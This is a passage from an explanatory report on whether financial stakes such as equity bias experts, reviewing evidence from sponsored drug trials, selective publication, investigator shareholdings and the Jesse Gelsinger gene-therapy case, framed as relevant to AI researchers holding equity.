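# Do financial stakes bias expert judgment? Evidence from medicine, finance and science, and what it implies for AI researchers who own equity

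## What a financial conflict of interest is and how its effect is measured

Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone paid for, and in one of the three with other funding (Oostrom, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, 2024).

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, could unduly influence a professional judgment. This definition follows the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the work of a US committee on medical research and practice. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guideline for planning randomised trials, uses much the same one. The primary interest is whatever the professional's role exists to serve, such as valid research or a patient's health. The secondary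 interest may be money, promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate than ambition, though the National Academies do not claim that money corrupts more.

A conflict of interest is a risk of bias, and it exists whether or not the money has affected anyone's judgment. A surgeon who owns shares in the firm that makes her implants has a conflict of interest even if she picks the best implant every time. According to the National Academies, outsiders mostly can't tell whether an expert's decisions were biased, though experts who take offence at the label often ask to be judged on those decisions. Research involves many small choices, a lot of them close calls, and even a full review of them would probably leave the motive unclear. People who are competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after it has caused harm.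 So researchers usually test whether stakes bias judgment by comparing many experts who have a stake with many who don't, and such a comparison shows little about any single expert.

### Financial stakes and equity

An expert has a financial stake in a question if the answer could make them richer or poorer. Fees, gifts, commissions, patents and shares can all create such a stake, but they differ in how closely the money depends on the answer. A speaker's fee is paid once, and the speaker's conclusions affect their income mainly by changing their chances of being invited again. A share changes in value with news about the company for as long as the expert holds it.

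Equity is ownership of part of a company. Many companies, including AI companies, pay their staff partly in equity. The simplest form is the share itself. The National Center for Employee Ownership's *Stock Options, Restricted Stock, Phantom Stock, Stock Appreciation Rights (SARs)* describes a stock option as the right to buy a number of shares, for a set number of years, at a price fixed on the day of the grant. If an employee has options on 1,000 shares at $10 and the share price reaches $50, she can buy at $10, sell at $50 and make $40,000 before tax. If the price falls to $8, she doesn't buy. An option holder therefore gains from a rise in the share price without losing equally from a fall. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share, or its value in cash, once she has met certain conditions, usually staying at the company for a given time. The IRS's *Equity (Stock)-Based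 Compensation Audit Technique Guide* (2024) groups all of these together because the value of each depends on the value of the stock.

Vesting is the process by which employees gradually come to own the equity they were promised, generally at set intervals, as NCEO (2026) describes for restricted shares. Under a four-year schedule with equal yearly steps, someone who leaves after one year keeps a quarter and forfeits the rest. When a company first sells shares to the public, its insiders, including employees, usually agree not to sell theirs during a lock-up period, most often 180 days. Vesting and lock-ups complicate the evidence on what employees believe, because someone who still holds shares in her employer may have been unable to sell them.

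### Four reasons why conclusions may suit the stake

If experts with a financial stake in a conclusion reach it more often than experts with no stake, the difference could have at least four causes.

One explanation is selection, where people or projects that already have a given view or quality end up with the stake, so the stake did not cause the view. A drug company spends its trial budget on the compounds it expects to work. A scientist who thinks a technology is promising goes to work for the company that builds it, and might have said the same things about it at a university.

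Strategic misrepresentation occurs when an expert believes one thing and says another because it pays. With sincere bias, the stake changes what the expert believes, so the expert would also act on the belief with their own money. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* lists places where such bias could enter a study: choosing the experiment, enrolling patients, interpreting data that call for judgment, and choosing the statistical method. It concludes that unintentional bias can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, because biased researchers don't know that their behaviour has changed.

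The fourth explanation is filtering by whoever decides what to publish, which can happen even when every expert is honest and accurate. If twenty sound trials compare two equally good drugs, chance alone will put each drug ahead in about ten of them. If the maker of one drug then publishes all ten of its wins and only five of its losses, its drug will have won two-thirds of the published trials. This tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones is called publication bias. Enough trials go unpublished to leave considerable room for it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a sample of 326 trial protocols from 2012, of which 70 (21%) had led to no publication ten years later. They attribute non-publication mainly to investigators and sponsors who never submit disappointing results, and much less to journals that reject them.

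Nothing prevents all four from operating at once in the same company.

### How a stake could change a sincere belief

People can't simply decide to believe what would make them money, so something else has to explain how a financial stake could bias their sincere beliefs. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Kunda proposed motivated reasoning as the explanation, which means weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one would like to be true. Kunda distinguished between a directional goal, which is to reach a particular answer, and an accuracy goal, which is to reach the right answer, whatever it is. Motivated reasoning, in this sense, serves a directional goal.

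On Kunda's account, someone with a directional goal still tries to be rational. He searches his memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion he wants, combines them into new arguments if he has to, and draws the conclusion only if he can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. But he retrieves only part of what he knows without noticing, and comes away with an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda borrowed from other psychologists. In her example, a student who wants to believe that he will do well academically recalls more of his past successes than of his failures, although he also knows things that would support the opposite conclusion.

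The need for a justification limits how far the bias can go. Kunda wrote that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and they often accept conclusions they dislike because the arguments are strong. If she is right, a financial stake should have little effect where the evidence is decisive and much more where a competent person could defend either answer. There is much more room for bias in predicting whether a young technology will prove dangerous in ten years than in judging whether a drug lowers blood pressure.

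In the 1970s, psychologists objected that people can reach self-serving conclusions without any motive, simply because they have different priors. A person's prior is the probability they give to a claim before seeing new evidence. A student who has always done well expects to do well again, whether or not she wants to. The selection explanation makes a similar argument about money, since a shareholder may have thought highly of the product before she bought the shares. Kunda thought the dispute had dragged on because researchers had neglected the mechanisms of motivated reasoning, so she built her case on those mechanisms.

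She also reviewed experiments on accuracy goals, which bear on whether wanting to be right could protect an expert from bias. People who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions, though in some of these experiments this happened only if they knew before seeing the evidence. In one experiment, people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant information. But the participants in these studies generally had no reason to prefer one answer to another. An expert with shares typically wants to be right and also wants a particular answer, and these experiments can't show which motive has more influence.

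### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers can distinguish sincere bias from strategic misrepresentation by looking at how experts invest their own money. An adviser who recommends a fund he privately thinks is poor will keep his savings out of it, while one who believes in the fund may well buy it. But someone who believed in the fund before anyone paid him to sell it will buy it too, so the purchase doesn't rule out selection. Holding equity also isn't evidence of belief or disbelief if the holder can't sell it.

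Random assignment removes selection effects. If a coin toss decides who gets the stake, people with and without it start with the same views on average, so any later gap beyond chance comes from the stake. If the stake also brings information, working out whether the gap is bias requires Bayes' rule.

To detect filtering, researchers have to find unpublished results in regulators' files or trial registries and add them to the published ones. If the gap between funders then shrinks, filtering accounts for the part that disappeared. Preregistration, which means publicly recording a study's plan and the outcomes it will measure before the results are known, makes this easier because others can see which registered trials never reported results.

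In their pure forms, the four explanations predict different results on these tests:

| Explanation | Would experts back the stated view with their own money? | Does a randomly assigned stake shift stated conclusions? | Does the gap shrink when unpublished results come in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Yes | No | No |
| Strategic misrepresentation | No | Yes | No |
| Sincere bias | Yes | Yes | No |
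| Filtering | Yes | No | Yes |

### Three units for the size of an effect

Studies of bias mostly report their findings as risk ratios, odds ratios or standard deviations, which are easy to confuse. For example, if 80 of 100 company-funded studies favour the product, compared with 60 of 100 other studies, the risk ratio is 1.33 (80% divided by 60%), but the odds ratio is 2.67 (80/20 divided by 60/40).

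A risk ratio is the likelihood of an outcome in one group divided by its likelihood in another. Here it is 80% divided by 60%, or 1.33, so the company-funded studies are a third more likely to favour the product. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a similar ratio from real studies. A systematic review of 75 methodological studies found favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often in industry-funded research as in other research, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.19 to 1.51.

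An odds ratio compares odds, meaning the number of studies with the outcome divided by the number without it. In the imaginary example, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4, for the company-funded studies and 60 to 40, or 1.5, for the others. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 1.5, or about 2.7. The same 200 studies give a ratio of 1.33 when proportions are compared and 2.7 when odds are compared, so the larger number does not mean a larger bias. In one sample of 190 trials, which Hróbjartsson and colleagues also cite, the odds ratio between authors' financial ties and positive results was 3.23. If half of the trials without ties were positive, that ratio would imply that about 76% of the trials with ties were positive, which makes a positive result about 1.5 times as likely, not three times.

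The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Measuring effects in standard deviations makes it possible to compare results from different scales. If patients' scores on a depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 8 points, and a drug improves the average by 4 points more than a placebo does, the effect is 4 divided by 8, or 0.5 standard deviations. A 10-point gain on another questionnaire with a standard deviation of 20 is the same size. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of half a standard deviation moves a patient from the middle of the group to ahead of about 69% of it.

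### Why a correlation does not give the size of the bias

The risk ratio of 1.34 is a correlation between who paid and what the researchers concluded. It doesn't show that the money made favourable conclusions a third more likely. Suppose 67% of the drugs that companies test deserve a favourable verdict, compared with 50% of the drugs that everyone else tests. If every researcher reached the right verdict on every drug, the risk ratio would be 67 divided by 50, or 1.34, without any bias.

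Oostrom found that, in trials of psychiatric drugs, pharmaceutical companies test more effective drugs than others do and compare them with weaker drugs. The choice of comparison is harder to classify. A trial that gives the rival drug at too low a dose will overstate the new drug's advantage, and one that gives it at too high a dose will make the new drug's side effects look mild. Such a trial may report its results accurately and still mislead a doctor who has to choose between the two drugs at normal doses.

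A correlation can also understate the bias, because the comparison group is rarely free of stakes. Governments and charities sometimes want a particular result, and researchers have studied their influence much less than that of companies. Funding declarations are also unreliable. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared the funding listed in protocols or registries with the funding declared in the published papers; the two disagreed in a median of 45% of cases. If some of the "independent" studies in a comparison received company funding, the measured gap will be too small.

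The size of the effect also depends on what is measured. The 1.34 figure is for conclusions, the part of a paper where authors have the most freedom. The evidence that funding changes the estimated effects of treatments is weaker. A review of eight studies found no significant difference on average between industry-funded trials and others, but it did find a difference of 12% (95% confidence interval 3% to 19%) in the subset of trials where the funder was likely to have influenced the design, conduct or analysis. Control over the work may therefore matter more than the payment alone. There is no agreed threshold at which funding becomes a problem, and no agreed curve relating the amount of money to the amount of bias, so it is hard to extrapolate from small stakes to very large ones.

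Comparing the same two drugs under different funders removes the part of the gap that comes from companies testing better drugs. But the Effexor and Prozac trials are too little evidence on their own. Effexor won thirteen of the seventeen trials, and if those results were assigned at random, the group of three trials would contain at most one win about 12% of the time.

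## Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

The risk ratio of 1.34 for favourable conclusions comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and four co-authors for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded by other sources. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, and earlier reviews had reached much the same results.

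Company-funded studies reported favourable results on how well the treatment worked 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). The reviewers graded this evidence as moderate in quality and the evidence on the studies' conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, and the interval, 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to be useful. Nineteen papers examined the size of the treatment effect, but in ways too different to combine, so the review provides little evidence of how much company studies favoured the product.

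Six of the papers checked whether each study's conclusions agreed with its own results. They agreed less often in company-funded studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found a similar mismatch in animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol. The studies without company money found larger effects, yet 18 of the 19 company-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a difference small enough to be chance.

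Cochrane's reviewers also compared the studies on the standard checks for risk of bias. Company-funded studies did no worse than other studies at assigning patients to treatments at random, hiding the upcoming assignments, tracking patients to the end and reporting all planned outcomes. They did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and assessors from knowing who got which treatment. The reviewers inferred an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain.

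Bero, the senior author, went further in a press release carried by Medical Xpress, *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), calling the review "definitive evidence" of bias. That is too strong, because the standard checks only cover how investigators ran a trial. They don't cover which drug the company chose to test, what it compared the drug with, or whether it ran other trials that were never made public.

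### Choices that make a good result likelier

Some of the gap probably comes from the questions companies ask. A noninferiority trial only has to show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than a preset margin, which is easier than showing that it is better. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* includes 57 company-funded trials that used this design or a closely related one, the equivalence trial, and 55 of them produced the result the sponsor wanted.

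The choice of outcome may matter too. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, measured how much better patients did on the new treatment than in the control group in 509 trials from three leading medical journals. They separated clinical endpoints, such as death or stroke, from surrogate endpoints, such as blood tests and scans, which stand in for something the patient would notice. In drug trials with surrogate endpoints, the new drug multiplied the odds of a good outcome by 4.1 when a company paid and by 1.66 when a nonprofit paid. There is probably a smaller gap in drug trials with clinical endpoints as well. The paper reported no difference between funders there, but the confidence intervals for the odds ratios, 1.55 with company funding and 1.29 with nonprofit funding, only just touch.

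More recent trials still favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Doctors tend to cite trials that succeed, so both percentages are probably higher than they would be for all trials. The comparison also includes no trials without industry funding.

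None of these comparisons holds the drugs constant.

### The same drugs under different funders

Oostrom matched trials that tested the same pair of drugs. She drew 509 published double-blind trials from two large collections, one of antidepressant trials and one of antipsychotic trials. Together they had 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients given the same treatment). She counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer had funded the trial or had ties to its authors.

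One such pair is Prozac and Wyeth's drug Effexor, which did better than Prozac in most of Wyeth's own trials. Oostrom's online appendix gives patient numbers for the trials that compared only these two drugs. In those that only Wyeth sponsored, 68.7% of patients on Effexor responded, meaning their depression score fell by at least half, compared with 61.3% on Prozac. In the single trial that neither drug's maker sponsored, the rates were 70.4% for Effexor and 70.7% for Prozac.

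She repeated this calculation for every combination of drugs with more than one kind of funding. For each drug, she took its lead over the other arm when its maker was involved and subtracted its lead when the maker was not. In head-to-head antidepressant trials, the average drug beat its rival by 4.9 percentage points with its maker's sponsorship and lost to the same rival by 1.6 points without it. The difference favoured the sponsored drug in 31 of 42 combinations. Many of these comparisons are based on little data, though. Paroxetine's lead over placebo was 14 points larger with sponsorship, but that estimate includes only one unsponsored arm.

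Oostrom converted the results to standard deviations to pool antidepressants with antipsychotics. Sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's lead (95% confidence interval roughly 0.07 to 0.27), which is about half the average lead of 0.35. A sponsored drug was also more likely to come top of its trial, by 28 percentage points on a base of 39%. Because these standard deviations measure the spread of results across trial arms rather than across patients, the 0.17 can't be compared with an effect in patients' questionnaire scores.

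When Oostrom ignored which drugs were in the trial, sponsored arms did better by 0.38 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for matched pairs. Part of the excess arises simply because placebo arms do worse than drug arms and never have a sponsor. But companies also favor better drugs and weaker comparators. The comparators in sponsored trials were 0.13 standard deviations less effective, judged by their results in other trials, than those the same drugs were tested against in unsponsored trials. Both innocent-looking explanations for Cochrane's risk ratios are therefore true in psychiatry, but a substantial gap remains when the drugs are the same.

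One worry about the 0.17 is luck. Suppose a drug does unusually well in its maker's early trials and wins approval because of them. Later trials by other people will then look worse even if nobody is biased. When Oostrom used only trials from after approval, the effect fell to 0.145, so luck of this kind explains at most a small part. Other changes to the sample mattered more:

| Trials compared | Effect of sponsorship (standard deviations) | Average lead | Effect as a share of the lead |
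|---|---|---|---|
| All published trials | 0.17 | 0.35 | 49% |
| Only trials after approval | 0.145 | 0.43 | 34% |
| Larger trials given more weight | 0.10 | 0.30 | 33% |
| Without trials from before 1991 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 31% |
| Antidepressants only | 0.215 | 0.36 | 60% |
| Antipsychotics only | 0.09 (could be zero) | 0.31 | 30% |
| Pairs with at least one trial free of company funding | 0.16 | 0.41 | 39% |
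| Pairs tested only by companies | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

A third of the lead is a safer figure than a half for applying this result elsewhere, because the effect is smaller in large trials and in newer ones. The last two rows are consistent with an effect of incentives. The gap is widest when one company's trials are compared with a rival's, where each company gains from a different result. Only 54 of the 509 trials had no sponsored arm, so much of the evidence is of this kind.

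Oostrom also looked at whether bias was larger when more money was at stake. Across 20 drugs, the sponsorship effect tended to be larger for those that sold more in the years after approval. The pattern is only borderline significant (p = 0.057), and the causation could run the other way, because favorable trial results help sell a drug.

### Trial design or unpublished trials

Oostrom tested whether companies get better results for the same drug by running trials differently or by withholding the trials that went badly.

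Her data on trial design covered the dose, the length and size of the trial, and the patients' age, sex, dropout rate and severity of illness. She estimated how well each drug performs under different conditions, then checked whether sponsors had picked the conditions that suit their own drugs. She found that they mostly hadn't. Her best estimate is that these choices explain 4% of the sponsorship effect, with a confidence interval from -38% to 45%. Design could account for a good deal more than 4%, because sponsors may also have made choices that don't show up in such data, such as recruiting patients who are more likely to take their pills.

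The evidence that selective publication contributes to the sponsorship effect is stronger. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. Among sponsored arms, a drug that did one standard deviation better was about 15 percentage points more likely to appear in a published trial. Among unsponsored arms, the difference was 3 points, which could easily be zero. In the unpublished trials, drugs did worse when their makers were involved than when they were not. This is what one would expect if companies were leaving unfavorable results unpublished.

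How much of the 0.17 this explains depends on how many more unpublished trials exist. Adding the 77 known ones cut the effect by 20%. To guess how many others there are, Oostrom checked 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them, about a quarter, in her data. If each known unpublished trial represents four like it, the effect falls by about 50%. If her whole dataset contains only a quarter of the trials that investigators ran, and all the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, the effect falls by about 90%.

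The 90% figure depends on strong assumptions. It counts each known unpublished trial nineteen times and applies a rate from 2006 to 2010 to trials that go back to the 1970s. Oostrom calls it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. But the first step uses only real trials and removes a fifth of the gap, so selective publication explains at least some of the gap and quite possibly most of it.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

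Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must report all their mid- and late-stage trials of it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results, so the FDA's reviews include trials that were never submitted to journals. In 2008, a team led by the psychiatrist Turner compared these reviews with the published record for twelve antidepressants, covering 74 trials and more than 12,000 patients.

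According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and the companies published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, the companies left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a form that conveyed a positive outcome, and accurately reported only three. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

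Selective publication raised the apparent effect of the drugs by 32%, from 0.31 to 0.41 standard deviations. On a depression questionnaire where patients' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, that is an increase of about 0.8 of a point. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* uses data from Turner's study, in which the effect fell by 10% to 41%, depending on the drug, when FDA results replaced published ones. Prozac's fell by 10% even though all of its trials had been published, so the journal articles reported a larger effect than the FDA's reviews of the same trials.

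Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013, in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022). Vilazodone was the clearest case of selective publication. Its FDA file held seven trials, two positive and five negative, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals.

A company can publish negative trials and still hide their results, as happened with desvenlafaxine. Two trials of the drug each failed on the outcome chosen in advance. They appeared only in a pooled analysis, which used a different method of handling patients who dropped out and reported a significant benefit. The separate, non-significant results were on the fifth page of the results section and not in the abstract. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the FDA's figures, the benefit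 was small (0.10 standard deviations) and could have been due to chance.

This comparison is between what a company told the regulator and what it told doctors about the same patients, so it needs no control group of independent trials. Neither the quality of the drug nor the choice of comparison treatment can explain a difference between the two versions. But the comparison can't detect bias in a trial's design or conduct, which would affect both versions equally.

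### After preregistration became a condition of publication

From July 2005, journals in the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors would publish a new trial only if its investigators had registered it before enrolling patients. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in those published afterwards, a statistically significant drop. The estimated effect was about zero in preregistered trials, but only 12% of the arms came from these trials, and the difference from the other trials is significant only at the 10% level.

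The antidepressant files show an improvement over the same period. Companies accurately reported 11% of negative trials for the older drugs and 47% (7 of 15) for the newer ones. Turner and colleagues found that selective reporting inflated the newer drugs' apparent effect by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older drugs. The inflation disappeared when they used only doses the FDA had clearly approved, but the FDA approves doses that do well in trials, so this restriction excludes many of the failures a company would want to hide.

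Preregistration wasn't the only reason reporting improved. A 2007 US law required companies to report results, lawsuits over antidepressants had drawn attention to the problem, and hiding trials had become less acceptable. Registration also doesn't guarantee publication, since three-quarters of Oostrom's registered trials went unpublished. The improvement was uneven, too. Turner and colleagues found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs, approved in 2013, but reporting for vilazodone, approved in 2011, was as selective as for any drug in the older group.

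### Withheld results and sincere belief

Much of the bias in this evidence lies in what a company releases, and it can occur without any scientist believing anything false. In a double-blind trial, the psychiatrist who scores the patients doesn't know which drug each patient is taking.

The data on selective publication don't show what the people who withheld trials believed. They may have known that the drug was weak and wanted to hide it, or they may have sincerely thought that a negative trial had enrolled the wrong patients and would only confuse doctors. A financial stake could make the second explanation easier to believe. The lower agreement between results and conclusions in company-funded studies is closer to evidence about judgment, because authors wrote those conclusions with the results in front of them. But some authors could have written conclusions they knew the results didn't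 support.

Filtering also misleads experts who have no stake. A psychiatrist with no company ties who had read every published trial in Turner's first study would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials and overrated the drugs in good faith. A company statistician who could see her employer's failed trials could have judged its drug more accurately. A researcher who surveyed both and found that they agreed would have been wrong to conclude that the money had made no difference.

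## Investigators who own a stake in the product they test

When a company funds a trial, the money usually goes to a university or hospital, and the investigator who runs the trial gains only indirectly, through her career. Her own fees, patents and shares are a separate stake. Comparisons of company-funded trials with other trials can't separate the effect of that personal stake from the effect of the funding, because the two tend to occur together. In one sample of drug trials, a lead investigator had a personal tie to the drug's maker in 84% of the industry-funded trials and in 31% of the rest.

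*Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) covers 195 trials from a random selection of papers published in major clinical journals in 2013. The researchers counted each paper's first and last authors as principal investigators, 397 people in total. As well as checking declarations, they searched the investigators' other papers, Google, patent records and a database of payments to US doctors. They found financial ties for 231 investigators (58%), including 34 who could have declared one in the paper but hadn't.

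Of the 132 trials with a tied investigator, 103 (78%) were positive, meaning that the drug succeeded on at least one main outcome, compared with 33 (52%) of the 63 trials without one. These figures give the odds ratio of 3.23 that Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite. When Ahn and colleagues adjusted for industry funding, the ratio rose slightly, to 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7), so funding doesn't explain the gap. When they also adjusted for the trial's phase, size, specialty, comparator and several other features, the ratio was 3.37.

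The trials without industry funding should be the most informative, because the investigator's own tie is the only company money in them, but there were too few to give a useful estimate. Their odds ratio for declared ties was 2.53, with an interval from 0.42 to 15.

Most of the ties were payments for services. Among the 397 investigators, 39% had advised or consulted for the company, 20% had taken speakers' fees, and 13% were its employees. Only 41 (10%) owned its stock, and 20 (5%) had a patent related to the study. Some had several ties, and 20% had ties of an unspecified type. Ahn and colleagues don't estimate the effect of stock separately, and 41 people would be too few for a precise estimate. The 3.57 therefore mostly reflects ties other than equity, and the effect of equity alone could be larger or smaller.

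### Trials whose authors declared shares

Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome in randomized controlled trials*, studied share ownership in the same 509 trials from three leading journals that they used in their work on effect sizes. They counted a trial as positive if the treatment did significantly better than the control on the main outcome. In 81 trials, at least one author declared shares in the company that funded the work, and 61 of these trials (75%) were positive, compared with 172 of the other 428 (40%). The shareholders' trials were positive about 1.9 times as often, which corresponds to a crude odds ratio of 4.54.

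They then adjusted for the source of funding and for the authors' other ties:

| Tie declared by any author | Trials | Positive | Crude odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 81 | 75% | 4.54 | 3.53 (1.59 to 7.86) |
| Employment by the company | 126 | 65% | 2.86 | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.96) |
| Grants | 182 | 57% | 2.05 | 1.35 (0.74 to 2.45) |
| Personal fees | 200 | 55% | 1.85 | 0.89 (0.48 to 1.64) |
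| Pending patent | 16 | 63% | 2.02 | 1.94 (0.52 to 7.30) |
| Issued patent | 15 | 67% | 2.43 | 0.78 (0.19 to 3.25) |
| Royalties | 8 | 38% | 0.71 | Not estimated |

Shares were the only tie that still predicted a positive result, but the numbers for patents and royalties are too small for us to conclude that only ownership biases investigators.

A simpler calculation supports the finding on shares. Companies alone funded 148 of the trials, and 74 of those had an author with shares. The paper's counts imply that 73% to 82% of those 74 were positive, compared with 43% to 53% of the other 74. These are ranges because seven of the 81 shareholder trials had mixed funding, and the paper doesn't give their results separately. So even among trials funded only by companies, the gap was at least 20 percentage points.

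The shares may not be the cause. Three-quarters of the company-funded trials had a company employee among the authors, and companies often pay employees in stock. When two ties overlap this much, a regression can't easily separate their effects, and Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado themselves advise caution. Their study doesn't distinguish a professor who bought shares from a company statistician who received them as pay, or $500 of stock from $5 million. Companies that pay in shares may also differ from those that don't, for example by having better drugs.

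Declarations are also a weak measure of financial interests. An earlier study of cardiovascular trials found no link between authors' shares and results, and Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado think this may be because authors then under-reported their interests. Under-reporting continues. Elsolh, Sikka and Hotte, in a summary published in *Abstracts of the 2024 Canadian Association of Medical Oncologists Annual Scientific Meeting* (Campbell, Gill and colleagues, 2025), examined 25 late-stage trials of cancer immunotherapies. They found stock or ownership interests for 13.6% of author entries. Of the authors they could check against the US government's payments database, 38% had ties they hadn't disclosed. The summary reports how common the ties were, but not whether they were associated with better results.

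*Investigator experiences with financial conflicts of interest in clinical trials* (Rochon, Sekeres et al., 2011) surveyed trial investigators in Canada. Of the 236 who had seen a conflict of interest in a colleague's research, 56 described a personal financial incentive, such as equity in the maker of the product, compared with nine of the 85 who reported a conflict of their own. Perhaps people are worse at noticing their own incentives, but the difference could also arise because each investigator has many colleagues and may remember the most striking case.

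### Jesse Gelsinger and Genovo

The best-known case involves a much larger stake than most of these. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a partial deficiency of a liver enzyme that helps clear ammonia from the blood, which he managed with diet and drugs. The trial used a disabled adenovirus to carry a working copy of the enzyme's gene into the liver. Its purpose was to find a safe dose, so the investigators didn't expect the 18 participants to benefit.

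James Wilson directed the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, sponsored the trial and had helped to develop the virus. *The Gelsinger Case* (Steinbrook, 2008) reports that in 1992 he co-founded Genovo, a company with the rights to market his gene-therapy discoveries. He and his family owned 30% of it, and the university owned 3.2%. Genovo also supplied 20% of the institute's funding, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Traber out, U. seeking successor* (2000).

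*The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (Robin Fretwell Wilson, 2010) reports that university documents implied that James Wilson's stake was worth $28.5 million to $33 million when the university approved the arrangement. In August 2000, eleven months after Gelsinger's death, another company agreed to buy Genovo, and James Wilson's share was stock then worth about $13.5 million. The stock price later collapsed, and he says he made far less.

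The university's conflict-of-interest committee reviewed the arrangement in 1995, and the minutes record a question about how Wilson could assure the university that his interest in Genovo would not affect his decisions. The committee let him keep the shares but made them nonvoting and barred him from the company's scientific advisory board. One sentence in the consent form disclosed that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in a successful outcome, but the form did not give amounts.

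The FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002), a letter to Wilson, sets out what the regulator thought had gone wrong:

- The protocol required the investigators to halt the trial if a single participant had a side effect of Grade III or worse. They carried on after two participants had Grade III rises in liver enzymes.
- They enrolled people whom the protocol excluded, including a man whose ammonia level was 91 micromoles the day before treatment, when the limit was 70.
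- They had agreed that any man would be the third person to receive a given dose, because men with the disorder may be more fragile. Gelsinger was the second person to receive the highest dose.
- They didn't tell participants that a monkey given the virus had developed a life-threatening clotting disorder.
- In August 1999, five weeks before Gelsinger's treatment, Wilson told the university's review board that there had been no serious adverse effects. Six participants had had Grade III side effects since his previous report.

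Gelsinger died four days after the infusion from a massive immune reaction to the virus. Steinbrook adds that Gelsinger's liver function on the day of treatment should have excluded him. But the first person to receive the same dose had only passing side effects, and monkeys given that dose had only minor liver damage. The university maintained that nobody could have foreseen the death.

Wilson contested many of the FDA's allegations, though he accepted that the consent form should have included the animal results. He said the prospect of financial gain had played no role in any clinical decision. In 2005, he, two fellow investigators and two institutions reached civil settlements with the government without admitting wrongdoing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005), the institutions agreed to pay just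 over $1 million in total, and Wilson agreed to five years of restrictions on his research with human participants.

### What the Gelsinger case can't show

Most of the errors kept the trial going or made it look safer than it was, as one might fear from an investigator with a large stake. But none of the violations in the FDA's letter concerns money. Gelsinger's family raised the equity in their lawsuit, according to *Legal liabilities in research*, but they settled, so no court examined whether the equity mattered. An independent panel appointed by the university's president thought such holdings may be unwise "even if, in reality, there is no practical effect whatsoever".

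Nobody can know whether James Wilson would have run the trial differently if he had owned no shares. He had built his career on gene therapy and would have wanted the virus to work anyway. Other people also prompted some of the choices that look suspicious. Bioethicists and patients' families had advised the team to enrol adults with mild disease rather than dying newborns, and the FDA had asked for the virus to go directly into the liver.

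Poor reporting was also common in the field. Steinbrook recounts that after Gelsinger's death, the US National Institutes of Health received nearly 700 reports of serious adverse events from gene-therapy trials, including deaths that occurred before his. At another medical centre, three of the first six participants in a trial had died. If many teams were failing to report harms promptly, equity may not be needed to explain why this team did.

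Owning shares in Genovo didn't simply encourage risk-taking, because a death was close to the worst thing that could happen to the company. Even a purely self-interested shareholder had good reason to obey the stopping rule. This is some evidence against a deliberate gamble, and it fits better with sincere overconfidence, which the shares may or may not have increased. The case is also famous because it ended badly, and founders whose trials went well don't get the same scrutiny.

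*The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* similarly says in a footnote that there will probably never be proof that a conflict affected a researcher's judgment unless the researcher confesses. If Kunda is right about motivated reasoning, a biased researcher might sincerely believe that the conflict had no effect.

### Investigators who believed in the product first

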